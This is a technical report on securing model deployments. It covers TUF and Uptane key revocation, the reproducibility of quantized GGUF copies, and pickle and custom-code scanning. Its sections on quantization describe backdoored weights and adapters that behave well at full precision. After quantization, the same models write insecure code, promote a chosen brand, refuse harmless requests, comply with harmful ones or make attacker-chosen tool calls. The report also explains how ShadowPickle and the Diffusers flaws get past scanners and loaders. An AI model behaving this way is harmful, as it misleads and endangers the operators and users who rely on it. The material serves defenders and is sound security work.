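Expiry dates are useful only if the machine's clock is set to the right date. According to Uptane's deployment advice, a clock that is too far ahead makes valid metadata look expired, and one that is too far behind lets an attacker replay old metadata. An isolated machine can't check the time over the internet. Staff can compare its clock with an independent source at each delivery, and the software can block changes that would set the clock to before the date of the last delivery. An error of a few minutes doesn't matter when metadata is valid for days.

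### Uptane's two repositories

The Uptane standard adapts TUF for vehicles, which may be out of contact long enough to miss a change of keys. It uses two repositories. People control the Image repository, which holds the software and signed metadata about it, and they don't change it often. The Director repository is mostly automated. It receives a signed report of what is installed on a vehicle, compares it with a private inventory, and signs a list of what each of the vehicle's computers should install.

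A computer that performs full verification installs software only if the metadata from both repositories agrees. The Director has to sign on demand, so an intruder who takes it over can sign new lists, but can choose only from software that the Image repository has also approved. The intruder could still roll the computer back to an old approved version. Uptane therefore recommends a release counter, which goes up with each new version and has to match in both repositories.

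Some vehicle computers are too weak for full verification and check only the Director's metadata. Uptane warns that an attacker who has the Director's targets key and can send traffic to such a computer could make it install malicious software. A machine that can run a large language model is powerful enough to do full verification instead.

The standard includes a case in which a manufacturer posts USB drives to owners and dealers to repair a keyless entry device. For such updates, Uptane describes an additional "Offline-update" role, which signs lists of images that may be installed together. The drive carries these lists, the images and up-to-date metadata from both repositories. Toradex's Lockbox, whose design derives from this work, is a collection of software, instructions and metadata that a person can carry to a device on a USB stick. The device can check the contents for tampering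 without contacting the update service.

An incident organisation could divide the work the same way. The people who approve packages would sign the list of acceptable versions, and someone on the evidence side would sign a separate list of which version each model host should run. This would help an organisation with many hosts or several offices, but with a single host it would add little to the rule that two people must sign each package.

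The ordinary Director also relies on a report from the vehicle, and a host behind an inward-only link can't send one. Staff would have to take a list of installed versions out by the export route, or use the offline method.

Published measurements of how well Uptane withstands attacks in real vehicles are hard to find, so the case for it rests on its design and on products that use it. The standard also does not cover malware inside a trusted package or attacks on the systems that build the software, so it would not have stopped the malicious release that LiteLLM's own pipeline signed.

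### Revoking a key at a distance

In August 2008 an attacker broke into a Red Hat system and used it to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login. Red Hat believed the signing key was safe inside special hardware. Samuel and colleagues treat the incident as equivalent to a stolen key because the attacker could have files signed. They also note that Red Hat had no secure way to revoke users' trust in the key or the packages. Around the same time, an attacker compromised the server that signed Fedora's software. Fedora then distributed its new key in a package signed with the old key, which the attacker might also have had.

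TUF avoids Fedora's problem by having a separate role replace keys. To revoke a targets key, the root role signs a new root file without it. To replace a root key, enough holders of the old root keys and enough holders of the new ones must sign the new file. Samuel and colleagues call this explicit revocation. Expiry is implicit revocation, because trust ends on a set date without anyone sending a message.

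The targets role signs a short list of package digests rather than the packages themselves, so revoking one of its keys does not invalidate the genuine packages. The remaining key holders sign a new list with the same digests, and a 500-gigabyte model already on the evidence side stays valid. With an ordinary signing key, rejecting the key means rejecting every package it signed until the publisher signs them again.

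A revocation reaches an isolated site only when someone brings the new root file. The organisation must put every root file later than the site's own on the disc, because the client checks each file with the keys in the one before it. A site with root file 3, for example, needs files 4 and 5 as well as the current file 6. The client checks the expiry date only on the last file, so a site can still catch up after a long disconnection even if the intermediate files have expired.

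An attacker who controls the deliveries can withhold the new root file, so the site keeps trusting the stolen key until, at the latest, its current root file expires. Samuel and colleagues consider a lifetime of several years reasonable for some projects, partly because frequent use exposes the root keys. That is far too long for a site that receives updates monthly and has an attacker in its network to rely on expiry alone.

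A phone call can shorten the delay. After a theft, the key holders call the site and read out the number and digest of the new root file, and staff install nothing until they have a file that matches. An intruder could make the same call, so both sides need to know each other's voices or use phone numbers they exchanged beforehand. Revocation prevents new installations of a bad model but does not remove one already running, so staff have to withdraw it separately.

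Replacing keys also lets clients recover from what the specification calls a fast-forward attack. An attacker with a stolen timestamp key could sign a file numbered one million, and clients would then reject the genuine file 42 as a rollback. When a new root file replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, the client deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files and accepts the lower numbers again. A team that writes its own version check needs a similar way to reset stored version numbers, or one false number could block every later update.

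### TUF and the model hubs

No public model hub or registry appears to apply TUF to model files. Sigstore uses TUF, but for its own keys and not for the models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares the protections of five model-sharing services. It lists scans for malware, unsafe pickle files and exposed secrets at Hugging Face, but no documented security measures at TensorFlow Hub. A company could use TUF in a private registry without announcing it.

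Hubs could adopt it by keeping the root role and delegating to each publisher the right to sign a list of its own models. *Diplomat* (2016) describes this kind of delegation for software repositories. It estimates from requests to PyPI that the method could protect over 99 per cent of users even if an attacker controlled PyPI undetected for a month.

The size of the snapshot file is a difficulty, though not a decisive one. When Samuel and colleagues tried TUF with PyPI, which then had just over 8,000 libraries, the file was about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed. At that rate of nearly 190 bytes per library, a hub with a million separately signed models would need a file of about 190 megabytes before compression. This would add little to the download of a large model, but it is a lot to download just to check for updates. The specification makes digests in the snapshot file optional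 to reduce its size, but omitting them brings back the weakness described above.

Until hubs change, an organisation can run TUF only for its own approved packages. The receiving machine can then check whether it has the newest version the team has approved, but not whether the publisher has released something newer. A compromised hub could hide version 8 from the fetcher, and the team would keep approving and signing version 7. Staff can reduce this risk by also checking the publisher's own website for new releases, preferably over a different network from the fetcher's.

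## Quantized copies and the gap between what is signed and what is run

A publisher's signature covers the exact files in its manifest, but most people who run a model locally use a quantized copy instead, because the original needs more memory than they have. The copy consists of different files with different digests, so the signature on the original weights can't be used to verify it.

llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, supports copies with as few as 1.5 bits per weight, whereas publishers usually release 16-bit weights. Its format, GGUF, stores a model in a single file. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of such files, cites an internet scan that found more than 320,000 publicly reachable services running self-hosted models. Nearly half used Ollama, which relies on llama.cpp.

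Quantized copies often come from third parties. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mind the Gap* that the better GGUF formats take a lot of computing to produce, so third parties commonly convert a new model and upload the results for everyone else. They counted over 70,000 models on Hugging Face in the most popular family of GGUF formats.

### Codes, scales and calibration data

Quantization programs split the weights into small blocks and choose a scale for each block. They divide each weight by its block's scale, round the result to a whole number called a code, and store the codes with the scales. The runtime multiplies each code by its block's scale to recover an approximate weight. Some formats also store an offset for each block.

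Suppose the scale is 0.02. A weight of 0.051 divided by the scale is 2.55, which rounds to code 3, and the runtime reads it back as 0.06. Any weight between 0.05 and 0.07 gets the same code. A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values, so a larger scale covers a wider range of weights but rounds them more coarsely. For many GGUF formats, the quantizer tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest total error.

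Errors in some weights do more harm than errors in others, so whoever makes the quantized copy can run sample text through the original model to measure which weights matter most. llama.cpp stores the results of this calibration in a file called an importance matrix, then penalizes errors in the more important weights more heavily when it searches for scales.

### How many copies an outsider can rebuild

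If an outsider could repeat the conversion and get an identical file, nobody would have to trust the quantizer. Software projects already work this way. In one release of Debian, a Linux distribution, independent rebuilds match for over 96 per cent of the packages. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) measured the equivalent rate for models, which they call the Independent Verifiability Rate.

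A survey in August 2026 covered the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For one file in each, the survey checked whether an outsider could find the full-precision weights, the version of the conversion program, any importance matrix, and the build environment. The build environment includes the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings used to build the conversion program. None of the 198 supplied all four.

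The zero is partly due to the format, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards. Nineteen named the llama.cpp release, but none named the compiler, processor type or arithmetic setting. An outsider could get full-precision weights and any importance matrix for 148 repositories, counting weights from the declared base model's repository. The number fell to 111 if the repository itself had to include a full-precision file. The zero therefore measures what publishers record and does not show that rebuilding is impossible.

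To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy from each of four repositories. All four belonged to one publisher, which disclosed more than most. With only the published information, they matched one file, an 8-bit copy. Two undisclosed settings explained most of the failures:

- **The recipe.** A copy can store different groups of weights, called tensors, in different formats. The model card gave only the name of a standard mixture, but for the newer models the publisher had changed the mixture. The real recipe can be read from the header of the finished file.
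- **Floating-point contraction.** When a program calculates a × b + c, some processors can do it in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The results differ very slightly. If two scales are almost equally good, this can change which one the program picks, and the codes change with it.

With both settings right, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 (Intel and AMD) processors. The x86 builds already had contraction off, so only the recipe needed correcting. On an Arm processor, five files matched. Two of the Arm failures came from blocks in which every weight was zero, because the two processor types stored different codes for the same values. The file that failed on both came from an older llama.cpp release, whose build adapts to the processor of the machine that compiles it. The best attempt to reproduce that file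 matched 170 of its 339 tensors.

The compiler option "-ffp-contract=off" removes the variation from contraction. Liu and Tsai converted one model into four formats on both kinds of processor. Three of the four files differed between processors with default builds, but all four matched with the option. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the option and 10.744 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to make the option the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

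Importance matrices are harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text and the same llama.cpp release, but none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published version. The differences were typically about five parts in 100,000, yet they changed 141 of the quantized copy's 335 tensors. Quantizers therefore need to publish the matrix itself, not just the text they used to calculate it.

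These results apply to llama.cpp's conversions on ordinary processors. They do not show whether anyone could rebuild NVIDIA's copy of GLM-5.2, which NVIDIA made with a different tool.

### What a quantizer's signature proves

A quantizer can sign its copy in the OMS format, like any other publisher. The signature shows who released the file, but not that the file is a faithful conversion of the weights named on the model card. If the quantizer has added a backdoor, the original publisher's signature will not reveal it.

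Liu and Tsai suggest that quantizers sign a list of everything that went into the conversion: the digest of the source weights, the recipe, the importance matrix, the build environment, and other parts such as the chat template. Other people could then repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log. Most users could rely on several matching results instead of repeating the conversion themselves.

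Until quantizers do this, a rebuild may differ from the published copy even without tampering. Liu and Tsai examined whether the size of the differences could reveal tampering, measuring each change against the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. In a 4-bit copy, differences unrelated to tampering affected 0.22 per cent of weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a weight's code by one typically moved the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as far. Their statistic counts the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations, and a companion check uses the largest single change.

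The statistic detects randomly placed changes once they affect 0.02 to 0.2 per cent of weights, depending on how many build environments the verifier must allow for. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could hide up to about two million such changes, or about 4.7 million by choosing blocks with small scales, though changes there affect the model least.

Targeted changes are more dangerous. Liu and Tsai edited the weights for a single word and made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Every edit was too small for the statistic to count. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried. One wrong word could be serious if the model is classifying a log entry as malicious or benign. They therefore rely on exact matches and use the statistic only to describe the problem.

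Rebuilding a random sample of the file saves little work. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks, a verifier who rebuilds k blocks chosen at random has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−km/N) of finding an altered one. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 are altered, the verifier needs to rebuild about 810,000 blocks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The verifier also has to download all the source weights to check their digest, so it is simpler to rebuild the whole file.

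### Weights that misbehave only after quantization

An exact match proves that whoever quantized the weights did so honestly, but the original weights may still be harmful. Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can publish weights that behave well at full precision but misbehave once someone converts them to GGUF, even if that person knows nothing about the attack.

The attack exploits rounding. In the earlier example, every weight between 0.05 and 0.07 produced the same code, so an attacker can change a weight within that range without changing the quantized copy. The attacker first trains the model to misbehave, then trains it to behave again while keeping most weights within ranges that should round to the same codes. The published weights pass their tests, but the quantized copy is still close to the malicious version. GGUF's search for scales prevents an attacker from calculating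 the ranges exactly, but estimates from the rounding errors were accurate enough for the attack to work.

The researchers tested three models and nine GGUF formats. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, in one common 4-bit format.

| Behaviour | Untouched model, full precision | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
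| Generated code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention a brand the attacker chose | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the untouched one, so it might have scored better on a security test. In a further experiment on four smaller models, the attacked versions complied with at most 14.7 per cent of harmful requests at full precision and with 75 to 93.7 per cent as 4-bit copies. One set of weights worked in all nine formats, so an attacker does not have to guess which one people will choose. However, the attack may take some skill to reproduce. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a smaller model in a preliminary trial and did not get a working backdoor.

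Rebuilding the quantized copy cannot catch this attack because the conversion is done correctly, so anyone who repeats it with the same inputs gets the same malicious copy, bit for bit. The signature on the original weights will also verify if the attack was already in them when they were signed. An organisation that converts the weights itself is still exposed, because the conversion activates the attack.

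### Testing the copy that will run

A team that tests the full-precision model and deploys a quantized copy has tested a different model from the one it runs. This can happen even when the team deploys the same files it tested, because some runtimes can quantize weights as they load them. Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, loaded the same files into two servers that differed only in whether they quantized on loading. The model used tools properly at 16 bits, but at 4 bits it made the attacker's chosen tool call in every test. The file digests were identical, so no check on the files could have told the two servers apart.

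The attack in Liu and Yan's main experiments also needed a trigger in the input. Triggered inputs never produced the malicious action at full precision, but after quantization they produced it in 76 to 100 per cent of cases with the most effective format for each model and task. An incident team therefore has to test the exact copy it will deploy, with the same runtime and loading settings, and record those settings when it approves the package. If staff later switch from 8-bit to 4-bit loading to free memory, they need to repeat the tests even though no file has changed.

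Copies can also fail without an attacker. *Broken on Arrival* ran 327 GGUF files meant for writing code and found seven non-functional ones in Ollama's official library. An earlier version of the study attributed the failures to defective conversions, but none of the five files it later rebuilt was corrupted. That leaves other possible causes, such as the recipe, the model, the chat template or the runtime. A short working test would have exposed these files even though an exact rebuild would have found nothing wrong.

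Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization can stop an attack without detecting it, by pushing the weights out of the attacker's ranges. Egashira and colleagues found that this worked, but the right amount of noise varied tenfold between two models, and too much made the model worse. They found the right amount by measuring how well the attack still worked, which a team cannot do if it doesn't know whether there is an attack.

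*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each part of the model before and after quantization on harmless text, then adding a correction for the main differences. In one test, an attacked copy complied with 88 per cent of harmful requests. Adding a small amount of noise reduced this to 33 per cent, while a compact version of the correction reduced it to about 2 per cent and used around 3 per cent more memory. The paper also reports that earlier defences largely failed against a newer attack that plants extreme values among the weights. The method is new, and these results come from its inventors.

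### Three policies compared

An organisation can quantize signed weights itself, accept a quantized copy signed by the original publisher, or rebuild a third party's quantized copy and compare the two.

| Policy | Main cost | Risk it removes | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantize in-house from signed weights | Downloading the full weights, computing time, and staff who can judge the result | A dishonest or compromised outside quantizer | Malicious source weights, a compromised conversion program, and mistakes by staff |
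| Accept the original publisher's signed copy | Little beyond checking the signature | An unknown third party, and changes after signing | Malicious source weights, and tampering during the publisher's conversion |
| Rebuild and compare | The same work as in-house quantization, plus finding the recipe, importance matrix and build environment | Unfaithful conversion, if the files match | Malicious source weights, and uncertainty if the files do not match |

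In all three cases the team still has to test the deployed copy, because none of them removes the risk of malicious source weights.

If the original publisher offers a signed copy, that is the best choice for most incident teams. It adds no new party to trust, and other users run the same file and may notice faults. NVIDIA's copy of GLM-5.2 is not an original publisher's copy, since Z.ai published the original weights.

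In-house quantization is practical for smaller models. The team quantizes the model in the staging area, where it can also use its invented test cases as calibration text. These may suit the model's future work better than general text. The team should keep its recipe, importance matrix and build settings so that it can make the same copy again.

A team that can rebuild a third party's quantized copy could simply use its own copy instead, though rebuilding to check the third party's seems the most rigorous policy. Comparing the two still helps check the conversion program, because a compromised program on one side would probably produce a file that did not match. When the files don't match, a team on its own cannot easily tell an attack from an undisclosed setting, and the safest response is to use its own copy. Rebuilding and comparing copies makes more sense for a group of organisations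 that share their results.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small file that adjusts a model for a particular task, such as sorting log entries. Most adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, so the model runs with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, an adapter of rank 16 contains 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in the table. Its small size makes an adapter easy to share and replace, and a team might be tempted to treat it as a minor update.

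Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* that an adapter alone can carry an attack triggered by quantization, even when the base model is genuine and unmodified by the attacker. They trained the adapter to respond to the rounding errors that appear when someone quantizes the base model, using five 4-bit methods so that it would work with most of them.

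| Adapter's task | Attacker's chosen error | Rate with full-precision base | Rate with 4-bit bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderating content | Marks unsafe content as safe | 7.3% | 47.7–94.0% |
| Judging financial news | Marks negative text as neutral | 1.3% | 94.3–100% |
| Choosing a software function | Calls a different function | 0% | 88.0–97.6% |

The harmless moderation adapter also made this error 7.3 per cent of the time at full precision, so the malicious one did not stand out. The attack reached 40 to 78 per cent with 4-bit conversion tools not used in training, but only 12 to 16 per cent with an 8-bit method. Merging the adapter into the base before quantization lowered the average rates only to between 43 and 63 per cent. The usual statistical measures of the malicious adapter's weights were almost the same as those of a harmless adapter.

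Li and colleagues propose a paired audit. The team runs the same examples, with known correct answers, through the adapter on the full-precision base and on the quantized base it plans to deploy. For each group of examples, it calculates

H = (answers that were right at full precision and wrong after quantization) ÷ (examples in the group)

and rejects the adapter if H exceeds a set limit in any group. With 60 examples per group, the audit caught the malicious adapter 100 per cent of the time in 14 of 15 combinations of task and quantization method, and 99 per cent of the time in the other. It wrongly rejected a harmless adapter at most 4 per cent of the time.

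Those figures are encouraging, but the attacks were broad and the examples covered the categories that the attacks targeted. The limit was 12.5 per cent for moderation and 50 per cent for the other two tasks. An adapter that overlooked only one intruder's address would change few answers in any group, so it would probably pass.

The audit also requires enough memory to run the base at full precision, which many teams lack. Teams without it can run the examples on the quantized base alone and compare the results with the correct answers. This still reveals the errors but not whether quantization caused them.

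The organisation should approve an adapter, its base model and the quantization settings as one package. Separate signatures on the adapter and the base do not show that anyone tested them together, so the organisation's own manifest should list both, and the approval record should include the settings. A change to any of the three requires a new audit. If an adapter fails, rejecting it is simpler if the team can do without it, but the team can also retrain it on the quantized base. Li and colleagues did this with up to 256 trusted examples and reduced the average attack rates to between 0 and 6 per cent.

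## Scanning for code that runs when a model is loaded

Staff have to load a model before they can test its answers, and loading some packages runs code that the uploader chose. This code runs before the model produces any output, with the permissions of whoever started the runtime. Scanners search packages for such code before loading. They find nearly all the malware that researchers have already collected from model hubs, but they do much worse against attackers who have studied the scanners. An organisation is therefore safer accepting only packages that contain no executable code.

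### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to a file, and many PyTorch model files contain one. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out in a small virtual machine. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, count 68 kinds of instruction, six of which can lead to the execution of arbitrary code. A typical sequence goes like this:

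1. Import the function that the file names.
2. Put the function's arguments on a stack, the machine's working memory.
3. Call the function with those arguments.
4. Keep the result as part of the finished object.

A genuine model file uses this sequence to call a function that turns stored bytes into a table of weights, but an attacker can use it to call a function that runs a shell command. Python calls both functions the same way, and the malicious file can still produce a working model afterwards, so the user may notice nothing.

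Researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, but people still use pickle because it is convenient and can store almost any Python object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle models in about 45 per cent of them in March 2025. The leading developers of open-weight language models now mostly publish in safetensors or GGUF. However, the paper also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training settings. A runtime doesn't need those settings to answer questions, so staff can delete the file. Some repositories also keep an old pickle copy of the weights beside the safetensors one.

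A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the header. The header lists each table of weights with its number format, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and never looks up a function by name. A checker can also confirm that these parts agree. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 table of 16-bit numbers must occupy exactly 33,554,432 bytes. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has been through independent security audits.

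### Code beside the weights

A package with safetensors weights can still run its own Python files if the operator turns on "trust-remote-code", as NVIDIA's launch command for GLM-5.2 does. Some models need this option. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a configuration file can describe a model built from standard layers, but not a new way of calculating attention or encoding word positions. The developer has to supply code for those parts, or every user would have to write it themselves.

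The option gives that code the same privileges as any other local Python program, so a file that defines a new kind of layer can also read passwords. Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five platforms, equivalent to about 2 per cent of the 2.1 million models on Hugging Face alone. Refusing models with custom code would therefore rule out few models, but some of those are important, such as DeepSeek-R1, the study's example.

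A team can often avoid the option by waiting for a runtime with built-in support for the new architecture. The code then comes from the runtime's developers, whom the team already has to trust. If the team can't wait, someone has to read every Python file in the package.

### Flaws in the programs that read model files

Even a format without instructions needs a parser, the part of a program that interprets a file's structure, and a parser can contain mistakes. Suppose a file's header lists a table of 1,073,741,825 four-byte numbers, and a parser written in C calculates the table's size using 32-bit arithmetic. The table needs 4,294,967,300 bytes, but a 32-bit result cannot exceed 4,294,967,295, so it wraps round to 4. The program reserves four bytes, then copies in far more and overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker can craft a file that uses this mistake to take control of the program.

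A scanner that looks for dangerous function names would find none in such a file. Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in safetensors or GGUF, but their judgement covers the formats, not every program that reads them. The best precaution is to check the lengths and positions recorded in the file with a small, separate program before the runtime opens it. Writing this checker in a memory-safe language, which stops a program from writing outside the space it has reserved, makes it harder to attack. The runtime also needs to receive security fixes promptly and run under an account with few permissions.

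### How the scanners work

Most pickle scanners read a file's instructions without running them and check the functions named there against a list of forbidden ones. Picklescan and ModelScan work this way, and Hugging Face runs versions of both on uploaded files. But Python has a vast number of libraries, and any function missing from the list gets through. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that it uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face and no scanner there detected it. Criminals have done this too. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found at least two models on the site that linked to malicious web shells and had evaded detection.

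Forbidden lists also cause false alarms, because some functions have both harmless and malicious uses. For example, "getattr" reads a named attribute of an object, and common training-settings files routinely use it. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98 per cent of the files flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face are harmless. Users who have dismissed dozens of false warnings will probably dismiss a real one too.

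Trail of Bits, which makes the scanner Fickling, argues for a list of allowed functions instead. A function qualifies only if it can't execute code, read or change an object's attributes, import anything else, or start another round of unpickling. The company examined 3,000 pickle files from popular repositories and found that most used the same few functions, so a short list could cover them. To test the list, the company made malicious files by injecting known kinds of payload into clean ones. The list caught all of the malicious files and passed 99 per cent of the clean ones.

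A restricted loader checks functions against an allowed list while the file loads and stops at the first one that isn't on the list. PyTorch's version, the weights-only unpickler, has been on by default since version 2.6. However, it refuses some harmless models, and the affected libraries sometimes switch it off in their own code. The text-analysis library flair does this, so a user who has never changed the setting may be loading files without this protection.

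Other tools load the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and record the operating system calls made during loading. ModelTracer raises an alert if loading starts a program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions. It does not check file reads or writes, so it does not flag a model that only reads a password file.

Ohayon and colleagues built SafePickle, a classifier that learns from examples which mixtures of instructions are typical of malware. It calculates what share of a file's instructions belongs to each of the 68 kinds.

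| Method | What it examines | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden list | Functions named in the file | Dangerous functions not on the list | False alarms about functions with honest uses |
| Allowed list | Functions named in the file | Allowed names whose code someone has replaced | Rejects unfamiliar harmless files |
| Restricted loader | Each import and call during loading | Replaced code, and harmful combinations of allowed calls | Refuses some harmless models |
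| Sandbox | Requests to the operating system | Actions it does not watch for, and code that detects the sandbox | Runs the malicious code |
| Trained classifier | The mixture of instructions | Malware that resembles ordinary files | Needs labelled examples, and its errors are hard to explain |

### PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall so that restricted loading would work with more models. A single list of permitted functions for every model either blocks some legitimate models or allows unsafe functions, so PickleBall generates a policy for each library. It starts from the source code that defines the library's type of model, identifies which functions rebuild an object of that type, and repeats the process for every type of object the model can contain. It then produces a list of functions that a file may import and a much shorter list of those it may call. If a file imports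 anything else, PickleBall substitutes a dummy and raises an error only if the dummy is used.

The researchers tested it on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. Scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners.

| Tool | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Harmless models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
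| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

PickleBall loaded 79.8 per cent of the harmless models, compared with 62.3 per cent for PyTorch's loader. Of the 51 harmless models it refused, 44 came from two image-recognition libraries, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11, largely because their files name the same functions inconsistently. It loaded 182 of the 189 models from the other 14 libraries, which is a better guide for a team that works with text. Generating a list took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing it added 1.75 per cent to the median loading time. Five of the libraries needed manual changes to their source code first.

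PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, which is a strong result from a modest sample. A tool that misses 3.5 per cent of attacks would have about a 5 per cent chance of blocking every one in a random sample of 84. These 84 were not random, since scanners had already found nearly all of them. PickleBall also can't stop an attacker from combining permitted calls in a harmful way, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

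Ohayon and colleagues report that SafePickle did better than PickleBall on the same data, with an F1 score of 81 per cent against 76. The F1 score combines both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × (malicious files caught) ÷ (2 × malicious files caught + false alarms + misses)

The counts in the table give PickleBall a score of about 77 per cent, and all of its errors are false alarms. A tool with a higher score may still let some malware through. False alarms are less serious for an incident team, which can usually find another model if a harmless one is refused, whereas a single miss puts malware alongside the evidence. On 727 files from Hugging Face, SafePickle scored 90 per cent and four existing scanners scored between 7 and 63 per cent.

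### ShadowPickle

PickleBall's test used mostly known malware. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) designed three new attacks and injected each into 1,000 harmless models. They ran five open-source tools on the resulting 3,000 malicious models, on 3,000 harmless ones, and on 85 malicious models that earlier researchers had collected from Hugging Face.

| Tool | Earlier malware caught, of 85 | ShadowPickle caught, of 3,000 | Harmless models flagged, of 3,000 |
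|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 85 | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 85 | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 63 | 2,681 | 0 |

The two forbidden-list scanners found all but one of the earlier samples and none of the new ones. They flagged no harmless models, but this is weak evidence that they rarely raise false alarms, because the test included only harmless models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged.

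Fickling caught every malicious model but also flagged 94 per cent of the harmless ones, whereas Trail of Bits reported 1 per cent. The two tests probably used different parts of the program. Trail of Bits measured its new allowlist, while Pradhan and colleagues ran a general safety analysis that also examines how data moves through the file. When they added PyTorch's allowed functions to Fickling's list, it still flagged 2,374 models, 2,370 of them because of the data analysis. Another 24 models crashed Fickling, and the study counted these as correctly passed. An organisation should count a crash as a failed scan, since an attacker may be able to cause one.

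The strongest variant evaded detection in 63 per cent of tests, averaged across five tools whose results varied widely. Picklescan and ModelScan missed all 1,000 examples, PyTorch's loader missed 961, ModelTracer missed 179 and Fickling missed none. The 39 examples that PyTorch's loader stopped had triggered an unrelated rule, and an adapted version got past the loader every time.

This variant works because PyTorch's restricted loader checks a function's name against an allowed list but does not check the code behind it. If someone has replaced the genuine code on the user's machine, the loader approves the name and runs the replacement. The victim must therefore first install a tampered Python package, perhaps because the model card lists it as a requirement. Pradhan and colleagues present this as the first bypass of the loader, but anyone who can get a victim to install a malicious package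 can usually run code without involving a model. The other two variants require the user to switch the loader off.

For the same reason, the attack is fairly easy to prevent. Pradhan and colleagues added a check that Python's standard modules come from their normal location, and PyTorch's loader then caught all 3,000 malicious models with no additional false alarms. A staging area gets similar protection if staff build its software from a fixed, approved image and never follow a model card's instructions to install packages.

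The study also covered four hubs and five scanners that run on Hugging Face, using a few uploaded samples instead of thousands. All five scanners missed the strongest variant, while Hugging Face's version of Picklescan marked the other two as suspicious. The results for the other hubs are weak evidence of scanner quality because OpenCSG's scanner did not process the uploads, and ModelScope and GitHub have no scanner designed for models.

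Pradhan and colleagues say they would disclose the attacks and their proposed defences to Hugging Face, PyTorch and Trail of Bits. None of the three appears to have published a reply or a fix. Scanner developers responded to some earlier attacks by extending their lists, and Picklescan now detects two of those attacks. Attackers can still get past the scanners by finding another function that the lists omit.

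### The Diffusers flaws

A safeguard can also fail because it checks something other than what the program loads. Like transformers, Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, is supposed to refuse a package's own code unless the user sets the "trust-remote-code" option. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes several bypasses, which the security company Zafran disclosed in July.

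In one of them, CVE-2026-45804, the check and the load used separate downloads. The library fetched the configuration file, confirmed that it did not call for custom code, and then fetched the whole repository. Unless the user had specified a commit, each request returned the newest version. A publisher who replaced a harmless configuration with a malicious one between the requests could get the malicious one loaded unchecked.

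Zaban and Shani measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), the advisory for this flaw, gives 0.5 seconds. An attacker can't time the file switch for a particular victim but can repeat it. If a repository has 10,000 new downloads a day, spread evenly, an average of 0.035 fall within any 0.3-second period, so the attacker would need about 29 attempts to catch one user. At one attempt a minute, that would take about half an hour.

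The other flaws did not depend on timing. In CVE-2026-44827, the loader turned an empty setting into the text "None" and, if the repository contained a file named None.py, ran that file, which the check did not look for. Three more variants share the number CVE-2026-44513. In two of them, the library skipped the check when the user loaded a model from a local folder. One of these could run Python files already in the folder, so it would have exposed a disconnected machine that loads models from an internal store.

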